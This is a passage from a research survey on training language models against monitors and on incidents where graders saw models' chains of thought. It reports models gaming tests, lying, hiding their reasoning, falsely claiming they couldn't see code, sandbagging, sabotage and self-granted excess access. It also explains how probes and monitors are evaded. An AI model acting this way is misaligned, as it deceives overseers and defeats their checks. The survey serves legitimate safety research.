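where the last part is the cost of false alarms. Honest work pays better when

s > 2(1 − a).

If the detector is 90 per cent accurate, honest attempts earn more reward than cheating once the model solves more than 20 per cent of the problems. The model was solving about 35 per cent when cheating usually began to rise sharply, so an honest attempt earned a reward of about 1.25, compared with 0.8 for cheating. The follow-up study reports these values. If the detector were 70 per cent accurate, the model would have to solve more than 60 per cent of the problems, so cheating would earn more at 35 per cent.

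The inequality implies that developers can make honesty more rewarding than cheating either by improving the monitor or by including problems that the model can solve. When the researchers added easier problems, the model cheated less, both with a monitor and without one. This is the most direct evidence for Nanda's view that training is safer when the model has an acceptable way to do well, because the researchers changed the difficulty within a single experiment.

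Even a large penalty may not deter cheating if honest attempts usually fail. *Steering RL Training* describes a run in which the penalty lowered the reward for most cheats, but the few that the monitor missed raised the average reward for cheating above the average for all answers, so training reinforced cheating. The researchers advise setting the penalty high enough that a cheat earns less on average than the small reward for a wrong answer in the right format, since honest attempts at hard problems usually produce wrong answers.

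### Toxic replies and toxic training data

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used the same kind of linear probe in two training methods. They took a version of Gemma 3 1B that had not yet had safety training and asked it to respond to toxic online comments. The probes predicted from the model's activations whether a separate text classifier would label the reply toxic.

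In the first method, the model wrote five replies to each comment. A probe picked the least and most toxic replies, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. The researchers also tried the average of ten probes and, for comparison, the text classifier. After training, they checked the model with held-out probes and with new ones. The original model gave toxic replies 23 per cent of the time.

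| Replies chosen by | Toxic replies, per cent | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Training on a probe's choices reduced toxicity without making the remaining toxicity harder to detect. The probes became less accurate when the researchers trained with only the text classifier, so leaving a probe out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model trained to prefer harmless replies to toxic ones on the basis of its activations has to keep the two distinct in those activations. However, the results come from one run with 100 test comments, so the gap between 11 and 14 per cent is three replies.

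The second method trained the model to imitate the toxic comments themselves, as a developer might do to learn from unfiltered social media. The loss was

prediction error + λ × the probe's estimate of toxicity,

and the gradient passed through the frozen probe to the model, much as in an explanation penalty. The probe's term did little. Ordinary training raised the share of toxic replies from 22 to 38 per cent, and adding the penalty lowered it only to 35. In a separate comparison, the researchers increased λ from 1 to 1,000 in several versions of the method and found no consistent trend in toxicity.

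The AUC of the probe used for training fell slightly, from 0.974 to 0.942, but fresh probes reached 0.973. The model still represented toxicity clearly, and Wehner and Fritz think training mainly lowered the scores of all texts and left their order nearly unchanged. If so, a monitor with a fixed threshold would miss more toxic text, and resetting the threshold would restore most of its accuracy.

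Wehner and Fritz attribute the weaker result to the gradient, which lets the model evade the probe directly. The training data could also explain it. The penalty applied to the same toxic comments that the model had to predict, and a model can't predict toxic text well by becoming less toxic. The easiest way to reduce both parts of the loss was to keep predicting the text and lower the probe's reading. DPO, by contrast, could always raise the probability of a milder reply that the model had already written. The two methods differ in both respects, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

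### When honesty earns enough

Probe penalties in reinforcement learning have produced both honest and evasive models. The other methods also had mixed results. Much of the variation is associated with how easily a model can find an honest answer and how much reward that answer gets. The table compares the experiments on both factors, and its third column gives g from the inequality, the extra reward for undetected bad behaviour.

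| Experiment | Honest option | Extra reward for undetected bad behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, GRPO | Repeat a fact from the prompt | 1 point | Honest only with a high detection rate or a strong KL penalty |
| Lies, DPO | The same | The same | Lies in under 25 per cent of replies |
| Made-up claims | Withdraw or correct the claim | None | Fewer false claims, and the probes still work |
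| Coding | Solve the problem, with about a 35 per cent chance | About 2 points on average | Varies with the probe and the difficulty |
| Toxic replies, DPO | Prefer a milder reply | None | Fewer toxic replies, and the probes still work |
| Toxic comments, imitation | None that predicts the text as well | Lower prediction error | Little change in behaviour |

The experiments on lies show that an honest answer needs a high reward even when it is easy to find. The truth was in every prompt, but GRPO still produced models that lied in over 85 per cent of their replies, because the truth earned a reward of 1 and an undetected lie earned 2. DPO used the same preferences and produced far fewer lies, so a bad incentive does less harm when the model can't try out ways to exploit it.

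The experiments compared here used different models, probes and amounts of training, any of which could explain some of the differences between rows. Cundy and Gleave kept the reward for an undetected lie at 2 throughout. Lowering it to 1 and changing nothing else would show how much of the deception came from the extra reward and how much from the detector's weaknesses.

Developers can estimate how often a model solves its coding problems and choose easier ones if necessary. The extra reward for a successful lie is harder to measure, because the model gets it only when labellers miss the lie. Experts could check a sample to estimate it, but the estimate would leave out any deception they also miss.

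Larger models may make it easier or harder to train for honesty with a lie detector. The detector's AUC rose from 0.981 on a model with one billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion, so developers could catch more lies for the same number of false alarms. But Cundy and Gleave expect a larger reward model to need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses, which would raise the detection rate needed for training to produce an honest model. They trained models only up to 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size.

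## Experiments on written reasoning, and a behavioural test of motives

The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* recounts earlier work at OpenAI showing that a language model rewarded for clean-looking reasoning can leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. Never grading the chain of thought, the obvious precaution, may not be enough. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes a worry among researchers that monitorability may be fragile to changes in training procedure more generally, and in some experiments the reasoning changed even though no reward depended on its content.

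### Penalties on the answer alone

Mowshowitz's rule lets developers train freely on a model's outputs. The research note tests whether such training also changes the model's reasoning. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on text puzzles, rewarding the right answer and applying a penalty that depended only on the final output. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would set off a detector, then answer with a short explanation. Each use of the word "detector" in the explanation reduced the reward. The word also became rarer in the chain of thought, and in some runs it disappeared.

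In another experiment, the model could type commands at a terminal and had to submit the size of the largest "island" in a grid of zeros and ones to a checking program. The researchers added a random number to the stored answer, so the model could pass only by cheating, either by reading the answer in the program's file or by rewriting the program. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the model's explanations, it almost disappeared from the chain of thought too. The model still read the answer from the file and passed as often as before, but it typically wrote "answer" instead. A search for the phrase would miss this, though a careful reader would probably notice it.

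The researchers then replaced the banned phrase with a language-model judge, which penalised any explanation that mentioned reading the checking program. The judge saw neither the commands nor the chain of thought, yet the model's reasoning also mentioned reading the program less and less. The judge's penalty score for the chain of thought fell from about 0.32 to 0.13. The pass rate was 82.6 per cent, against 93.8 per cent without the penalty. Since the model could pass only by cheating, the penalty reduced cheating somewhat, but it reduced talk of cheating much more. In most attempts the model claimed that it couldn't see the code, sometimes in the same turn in which it opened the file. In a single run four times as long, the score fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87 per cent, so more training doesn't seem to have made the model more honest.

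*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* proposes two reasons why penalising a model's answers can also change its written reasoning. The same weights produce both, so a habit of leaving something out of one may spread to the other. The answer also depends on the reasoning that comes before it. Suppose the model mentions its cheating in 80 per cent of answers when the reasoning has mentioned it, and in 10 per cent when it hasn't. If each answer that mentions cheating receives a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 0.8 when the reasoning mentions cheating and 0.1 when it doesn't. Training therefore favours reasoning that leaves the cheating out, even though the penalty is based only on the answer.

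This effect shows up in the policy-gradient update. Let g_c be the gradient of the log-probability of the chain of thought, and g_a the gradient of the log-probability of the answer given that chain of thought. If r is the reward for the task and q is the (negative) reward from the judge, the usual update is

(r + q)(g_c + g_a).

In a comment, one of the researchers suggests removing the product of q and g_c, which leaves

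r g_c + (r + q) g_a.

The judge then no longer directly reinforces silent reasoning. But g_a still changes weights the model uses to write its chain of thought, so this step addresses only one of the two causes. To address the other, the researchers tried a simple version of a proposal by Kokotajlo, in which one model writes the chain of thought and another writes the answer. In the detector puzzle, this sometimes kept the penalised word in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs. They hadn't combined it with the modified update, so the answer's dependence on the reasoning could still have caused some of the spillover.

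Commenters on the note listed several reasons for caution. The model is small and may barely distinguish its reasoning from its answer, the penalty targets disclosure almost directly, and the model can succeed only by cheating. The cheat is also so simple that the model hardly needs to reason about it, so hiding it in the chain of thought takes almost no effort, and c in the earlier inequality is close to zero. The experiments don't show that a model could hide reasoning it needs as working memory. The researchers reply that the effect was easy to produce, since the two banned terms were the first they tried, though they needed several attempts to find a judge that worked.

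### A KL penalty on the reasoning

A KL penalty in training can also put pressure on the chain of thought. In a preliminary 2026 investigation, researchers trained open-weight models on coding problems they could solve less than 2 per cent of the time. The prompt described ways to cheat the tests and asked the models not to use them. The models learned to cheat with or without a KL penalty. Olmo-3-32b usually described the cheat in its reasoning when trained without the penalty. It cheated without mentioning this more often when trained with the penalty, and the difference appeared in all three repeated runs. In Qwen-2.5-32b, unmentioned cheating was already common without the penalty and rose to nearly 100 per cent with it.

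This result is awkward for developers, because in Cundy and Gleave's experiments a strong KL penalty kept models honest. Both results are possible because, under the earlier formula for the optimal model, two behaviours with the same reward stay in the same ratio as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model mentions cheating in 1 of every 1,000 chains of thought and cheats in half of those cases, and that it also cheats in 1 of every 200 of the rest. It then produces about ten silent cheats for every open one. If the reward for cheating is large, training makes both kinds far more common, but the ratio stays at about ten to one.

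The investigation's results suggest that three conditions have to hold together:

- The task contains a cheat that earns reward.
- The model can find the cheat without writing out its reasoning.
- The KL penalty covers the chain of thought as well as the answer.

If the model has to reason its way to the cheat, the reward for cheating also reinforces that reasoning, and this reinforcement can outweigh the KL penalty. Applying the penalty only to the code cut mismatches by about half. The example above implies a larger fall, because the reference model is much more likely to write cheating code after reasoning that mentions cheating. So something else must also have helped keep the cheat out of the model's written reasoning.

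Adding a small penalty for reasoning that didn't match the code, 0.5 against a reward of 4 for a successful cheat, made the models describe their cheating again. But this remedy trains on a judgement of the chain of thought, so it carries the risks of doing that. The models that described their cheating also behaved worse on other tests of misalignment. The models had only three fixed and fairly easy cheats to learn, and a language model judged whether the reasoning matched the code. Outsiders also don't know which leading companies still use KL penalties in this way.

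### Training for faithful reasoning

If training can make a chain of thought less informative, it might also make it more informative. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, used six measures of faithfulness. They trained models to score well on one measure and checked whether the models also improved on others.

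| Measure | What the researchers do | Sign of faithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short | The answer becomes less likely |
| Adding a mistake | Insert an error in the reasoning | The answer becomes less likely |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with dots | The answer becomes less likely |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the start and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
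| CC-SHAP | Estimate how much each input word contributes to the reasoning and to the answer | The two patterns match |
| Unlearning | Train the model to forget what one step states | The answer changes |

The model wrote 40 chains of thought for each multiple-choice question. The researchers scored them on one measure, then trained the model either to imitate the best one or, with DPO, to prefer the best to the worst. They did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions, one on elementary science and one on logic. CC-SHAP required too much compute for training, so they used it only as a check.

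Training on one of the four measures that edit the reasoning improved another of the four in 96 of 144 comparisons. But training on the measure that adds a mistake worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, including all six on the science questions. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because the paraphrasing measure rewards a model for ignoring changes to the text, while the mistake measure rewards it for responding to them.

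They recommend unlearning as the most reliable training target because it improved the other measures in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. The logic count leaves out one model's imitation run, which did exceptionally badly. Including it makes the count 24 of 30, and the total across both sets of questions 80 per cent. Training on the four text-editing measures improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, or 83 per cent, with that model's runs included, so the counts don't show that unlearning is the better target. A stronger argument for unlearning is that the text-editing measures vary greatly as substitutes for it. On the logic questions, training on filler improved the unlearning score about 79 per cent as much as training on unlearning directly, while training on early answering improved it only 23 per cent as much.

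In one example, a model's early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92 after training, but its answer was still wrong. Asked which wheel would stop a car quickest, the model chose the one with wet brake pads. Its original reasoning favoured dry pads, which contradicted its choice. After training, its reasoning was that water increases friction by acting as a bonding agent. The score rose because the reasoning now supported the answer. In eight other examples that improved sharply only on the adding-a-mistake score, the main change was that the model had cut redundant text.

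Transfer was also partial in Friedrich and colleagues' classifiers. The gradient penalty removed the decoy patch from the input-gradient maps but not from the Grad-CAM and LIME maps. They could check which maps were right by testing the classifiers on images with random patches. Sun and colleagues have no equivalent test. They acknowledge that nobody knows the models' true reasoning and that all six measures are proxies for faithfulness, so two measures could agree because they share an error.

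Accuracy can't replace such a test, because a model can answer better without reporting its reasons more truthfully. Accuracy rose in every run on the science questions, by 6 to 8 points on average. Training on randomly chosen chains of thought would help to separate gains in accuracy from gains in faithfulness, as random image regions did for visual question answering. Reasoning can also be faithful without being good, as when a model writes "I'll skip the tests" and then skips them. This training is meant to keep a monitor informative, and developers would still have to deal with whatever the monitor finds.

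### Changing what a model believes about its reward

A developer can also test a model's reasons without reading its reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what its grader prefers. A test for reward-seeking has to make the grader's wishes conflict with the developer's, much as moving the stars and moons made location conflict with shape. The grader's preference is usually not part of the input, so Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about it.

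The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, written as if a false claim about preferences were true. Stating the claim in the prompt works badly, because the model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show an AI acting on those preferences, since the model might simply imitate it.

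Changing one belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts using it, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the model. One learned that the grader G prefers feature f and the developer D prefers its opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy shows feature f, the gap is

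R(G prefers f, D opposes f) − R(G opposes f, D prefers f).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. If the documents merely made f more prominent, they would tend to raise both rates and leave the gap unchanged.

The researchers applied the test to copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at several points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could finish its work only by using it. Early in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. Late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. A second task, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar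 result.

The test also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and the developer, changed little. This difference makes it less likely that the later model had simply become better at absorbing documents. The gaps in the grader's favour clearly grew on two of the four main sets, but the results were mixed on the other two.

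To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party. The test mostly identified the right one, but on three of the four main sets, a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had favoured the grader from the start, and the gap did move towards users. The test therefore seems better at tracking changes in a model than at showing whose preferences it puts first. It also gave the expected result on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

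A behavioural test can catch actions that a chain-of-thought monitor would miss. In separate tests without invented documents, two copies of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So at least 7 per cent of transcripts contained such an action without open reasoning about graders.

The method changes the model it tests, unlike a shifted test set. The researchers have to assume that the documents alter only the intended beliefs, and they did not broadly compare the models before and after. A gap near zero is also hard to interpret. The model may not be optimising for the grader, or it may have failed to recall the documents during the task, which happened more often in complex settings. A more capable model might detect that the belief was implanted and hide its response. The evidence that reward-seeking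 grows comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks.

Even a reliable gap doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid modification, and the two could act very differently if nobody were grading them. The test also can't show what a model would do without a grader, since both copies believe one exists.

Højmark and colleagues count a monitor as a kind of grader, so developers could adapt the method to a model trained against one. They could teach one copy of the model that the monitor flags a certain behaviour and another copy that the monitor permits it, then compare how often the two copies behave that way. But this would detect only evasion that depends on the model's beliefs about the monitor. If training had reinforced a way of cheating that happened to go unflagged, the model could keep using it regardless of those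 beliefs, and both copies would cheat equally often.

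## Incidents in which graders saw the reasoning of released models

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders read the reasoning of several models during training. These graders are language models that score trajectories (full records of single attempts at a task), and their scores feed into the reward. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered the error after it built a system to detect this kind of grading automatically and ran it on past training runs.

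Nobody had told the graders to punish bad reasoning, so the error amounted to training against a monitor only if the reasoning changed their scores. OpenAI compared graders that could read the chain of thought with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not read it and had slightly different prompts. OpenAI also found that a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found no effect on this measure, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

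OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. The amounts of training it tried did not change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning is. In all but one experiment, the grading affected more samples than it had in any of the released models.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

The monitorability measure comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers. For a monitor that looks for cheating, the score is

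true positive rate × true negative rate,

which means the share of cheats that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of honest attempts that it leaves alone. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Guan and colleagues rejected F1, a more common measure, because it depends on how often the model cheats. F1 combines the share of cheats that the monitor flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose a monitor classifies 99 per cent of cheats and 99 per cent of honest attempts correctly. Its F1 is 0.99 if the model cheats half the time, but only 0.66 if the model cheats 1 per cent of the time, because half the flags are then false alarms. Multiplying the monitor's accuracy on cheats by its accuracy on honest attempts gives 0.98 in both cases. A developer comparing a model before and after training needs a measure unaffected by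 the cheating rate, since training can change that rate too.

The researchers also need to know what the model did without relying on its reasoning. They use three kinds of evaluation:

- Outcome-property evaluations use tasks in which the result reveals the behaviour. For example, a model that passes the tests on an impossible coding task must have cheated.
- Process evaluations use problems that experts believe have only a few possible solutions. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor has to find one of those solutions in its reasoning. Wrong answers don't provide clear negative cases, so the researchers set the true negative rate to 1.
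- Intervention evaluations change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.

Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because some answers would have matched the hint anyway. In one of the paper's examples, a model chooses the hinted answer 25 per cent of the time without the hint and 85 per cent with it. The hint must therefore explain at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or 71 per cent of the matching answers. A monitor that flags this share gets the maximum sensitivity score. But the model follows the hint 80 per cent of the time and guesses the rest, so a monitor could get that score while missing a quarter of the answers the hint caused.

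To see whether the evaluations would detect damage, Guan and colleagues trained two models, each about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, to obscure their reasoning. They rewarded one for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, mostly because its chains of thought became much shorter, and some eventually consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". They penalised the other model for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Its monitorability fell slightly on the impossible coding tasks but not generally.

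Guan and colleagues suspect that the second effect was small because the three topics rarely came up in training. They suggest that narrow, accidental pressure on reasoning may not spread to other subjects. That would be good news for OpenAI's released models, but it would also make an average score a poor way to detect narrow damage. If one of the 13 evaluations fell by 0.13 and the others didn't change, a simple average would fall by only 0.01.

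### A thought too rare to move the average

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. In its review, Redwood estimates that the evidence removes about 80 per cent of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have added about deploying these models. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but both checks could have missed a small or narrow one.

The review gives an example in which GPT-5.4 Thinking writes about wanting power in 0.1 per cent of the graded trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. Since the grader scored 1.5 per cent of all trajectories, the share with a lower reward is

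0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 15 in a million. Over the course of training, the model could learn to stop mentioning that it wants power while continuing to want it. If nothing else in its reasoning changed, the monitorability score would stay the same. Comparing the graders might not reveal the problem either. If a small change of prompt makes two graders disagree in 3 per cent of cases, an additional disagreement in 0.1 per cent would be hard to notice.

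Whether 15 trajectories in a million are enough to change the model depends partly on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood Research guesses that the run could have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the penalised trajectories would contain about 150 million.

According to the review, even this fraction is plausibly more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. But its figure of 150 in a million comes from multiplying the two percentages incorrectly. That figure would be right for a grader whose score depended on the reasoning in 1 per cent of cases, but is ten times too high for the rare thought.

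Rarity should also slow the change. In the earlier policy-gradient example, the push on each behaviour was proportional to how often the model produced it. By the same formula, a penalty pushes about 90 times less on a thought that occurs in 0.1 per cent of trajectories than on one that occurs in 10 per cent, and the push weakens as the thought becomes rarer. However, the model probably doesn't need to mention wanting power to complete its tasks, so the reward for the task would not counteract the penalty.

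OpenAI's experiments don't settle this, because training may change some properties of reasoning faster than others. A result about how much confidence a model expresses in its reasoning may not apply to rare remarks about bad intentions. Redwood Research would like OpenAI to run similar experiments on such remarks.

The review puts the chance that the grading suppressed such remarks at about 3 per cent. Even if it did, according to the review, a monitor would probably still catch most harmful actions, because the model would likely still reason about them in its chain of thought. Losing evidence of any bad aims the model had would be the greater harm. Later models that learn from its outputs could also inherit the problem.

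OpenAI's staff told Redwood Research that they thought the rare-thought scenario was unlikely but could not explain why. They may have good reasons, since they and their monitors could have read enough trajectories to notice such remarks. They also revised their post to answer Redwood Research's most important questions. The review describes the revised post as very reasonable for a reader who gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspects selective reporting.

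### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic had already reported a larger error in its 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. The code that computes rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes, or attempts at a task. In some cases a preference model, a kind of reward model, also had access. The error occurred in three types of task: using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives the 8 per cent figure only for Mythos Preview, though Redwood Research applies it to all three models.

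Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the model became better at reasoning without writing its thoughts down, or at keeping secrets.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other incidents. A separate error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, had also influenced its training, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear to staff whether to avoid this. Anthropic's *Pilot risk report* (2025) attributes this to internal miscommunications that became clear only when METR, which evaluates AI models, asked about them. Anthropic then changed some of its practices.

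In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 documentation saying that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. Two separate errors then exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 to graders. A company can break its policy against grading reasoning by accident, so outsiders also need to know how it checks that training follows the policy.

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have caught the larger error with little effort by inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8 per cent of episodes are affected, the chance that none of the 100 examples contains the error is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The chance is 22 per cent for an error that affects 1.5 per cent of episodes, as in GPT-5.4 Thinking, and 99 per cent for one that affects 0.01 per cent.

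Redwood Research also suggests an automated test: the developer changes only the chain of thought in a recorded trajectory and checks whether the reward changes. This is similar to changing a shortcut within an image and measuring the effect on a classifier's score, but here the developer is testing the grader. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error would have taken a few hours of work, and that building a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken about two weeks. It admits it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic.

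The organisation is more worried about Anthropic's procedures than about damage to these models. It expects such mistakes to become more likely and more dangerous as companies hand more of AI development to AI systems. It also credits Anthropic for reporting the errors and notes that the company's safety case did not rely heavily on the chain of thought.

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, noting that its models openly described their intent to misbehave. OpenAI later disclosed an incident of its own, so frank reasoning is weak evidence that no grader has seen it.

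Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He suspects spillover from training on answers, because Claude models sometimes reason in their answers. He doesn't think the accidents in which graders saw the reasoning are the main cause.

### Deliberate control of the chain of thought

A model might also hide its reasoning deliberately, without training that rewards this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports a test of this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing it only in lower-case letters or avoiding certain keywords. A model's controllability is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

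The 13 models tested scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but longer reasoning lowered the scores. In one open-weight 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that somebody was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

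OpenAI considered these results reassuring but acknowledged that following harmless instructions is only a proxy for concealing a harmful plan. It also warned that training pressure on the chain of thought could reduce monitorability even if controllability stayed low. Training can make a model mention a topic less often even if the model can't omit that topic on request. The test therefore can't show whether the accidental grading changed what these models write.

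In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to the news site Forkast, its controllability was 60.9 per cent, up from 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability fell. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

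When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being caught. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This doesn't establish that Astra behaved better, because less revealing reasoning would also reduce the number of flags if they depend partly on the chain of thought. Astra also did better than Sol on OpenAI's tests of whether a model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope, which is some evidence that its behaviour improved.

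### Comparisons without an untouched copy

The cause of the drop in Astra's monitorability can't be inferred from the drop alone. Forkast links it to recurrent depth, a design in which the model passes its activations through some of its layers repeatedly before writing the next token. This lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. But Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were mainly worried that other companies would copy the design and take it further, not that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

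Similarly, the grading may have affected GPT-5.4 Thinking even though its score stayed constant. Guan and colleagues measured monitorability during the training of two other OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early in both runs and then mostly levelled off, with a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. These changes largely followed the length of the chains of thought. If grading lowered a model's monitorability by 0.05 while longer reasoning raised it by 0.05, a developer would see no change.

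To isolate the effect of grading, a developer needs to train a second copy of the model, changing only the grading. The rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant is therefore the best available evidence that accidental grading did not reduce monitorability. But the result might not hold for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it covers only what the score measures.

In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of cases with long chains of thought, compared with about 0 per cent for earlier Claude models. The error that let graders see the models' reasoning could have contributed to this increase. But it also affected Opus 4.6, so comparing the two models can't separate the error's effect from that of Mythos Preview's greater capability.

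A reader of Redwood Research's post wondered whether control over the chain of thought differed between coding tasks and the three types of task that the error affected. Comparing them could partly substitute for having an unaffected copy of the model. For example, Mythos Preview might mention its cheating in 60 per cent of coding tasks and 40 per cent of office tasks. That gap could exist because office work requires less written reasoning. But if an earlier, unaffected model had rates of 60 and 55 per cent, the gap would have grown from 5 points to 20, and the error might have caused the increase. The comparison would underestimate the error's effect if a habit learned in office tasks had spread to coding.

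Even a full rerun might not produce a copy free from pressure on its reasoning. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains models on the outputs of previous ones. Comparing the original model with a rerun can measure the effect of the latest error, but not the effects that both inherited.

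### Company policy on grading reasoning

OpenAI says it is committed to not directly optimising the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. In September 2026, it described preserving the ability to monitor them as a core goal of its research. It had earlier promised to report controllability and monitorability for new frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It has also released evaluation data and code that other developers can use, and added results from the full set of evaluations to its documentation for several older models.

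The word "directly" leaves room for other kinds of pressure, such as spillover from training on answers. Guan and colleagues also mention deliberative alignment, a safety-training method with one step in which the reward depends on the content of the chain of thought.

Anthropic says it doesn't train against monitors that read activations or chains of thought, with two exceptions. One is the error that affected 8 per cent of episodes. The other is that filters with access to the chain of thought selected some of the earlier models' transcripts used to train Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats its audits and its training and deployment monitors as a held-out test set. When one reveals a problem, staff build a separate evaluation that reproduces the problem, use that evaluation to develop a fix, and take the training data from a third source. Mowshowitz would still count this as a mild form of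 the pressure he warns about, and Anthropic accepts that the monitors influence training indirectly.

Anthropic has also tried to remove the incentive to hide bad behaviour. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes gave themselves more access than they should have or destroyed things while working around an obstacle, so Anthropic added training tasks that rewarded the model for avoiding such behaviour but not for completing the task. A hidden violation earns nothing extra in those tasks, so g is zero there in the inequality g > c + λp. Ordinary tasks still reward results, so the incentive could remain in them.

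The two companies can also choose which models they deploy. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that a smaller model allowed to reason for longer could come close to the performance of a larger one while being easier to monitor, though it had trained each model in the comparison only once. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". It may be justified where an undetected failure would be serious.

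After Astra's release, Kokotajlo urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would have to cover model design as well as grading, because a company could hide every chain of thought from its graders and still build a model that does most of its reasoning in its activations.
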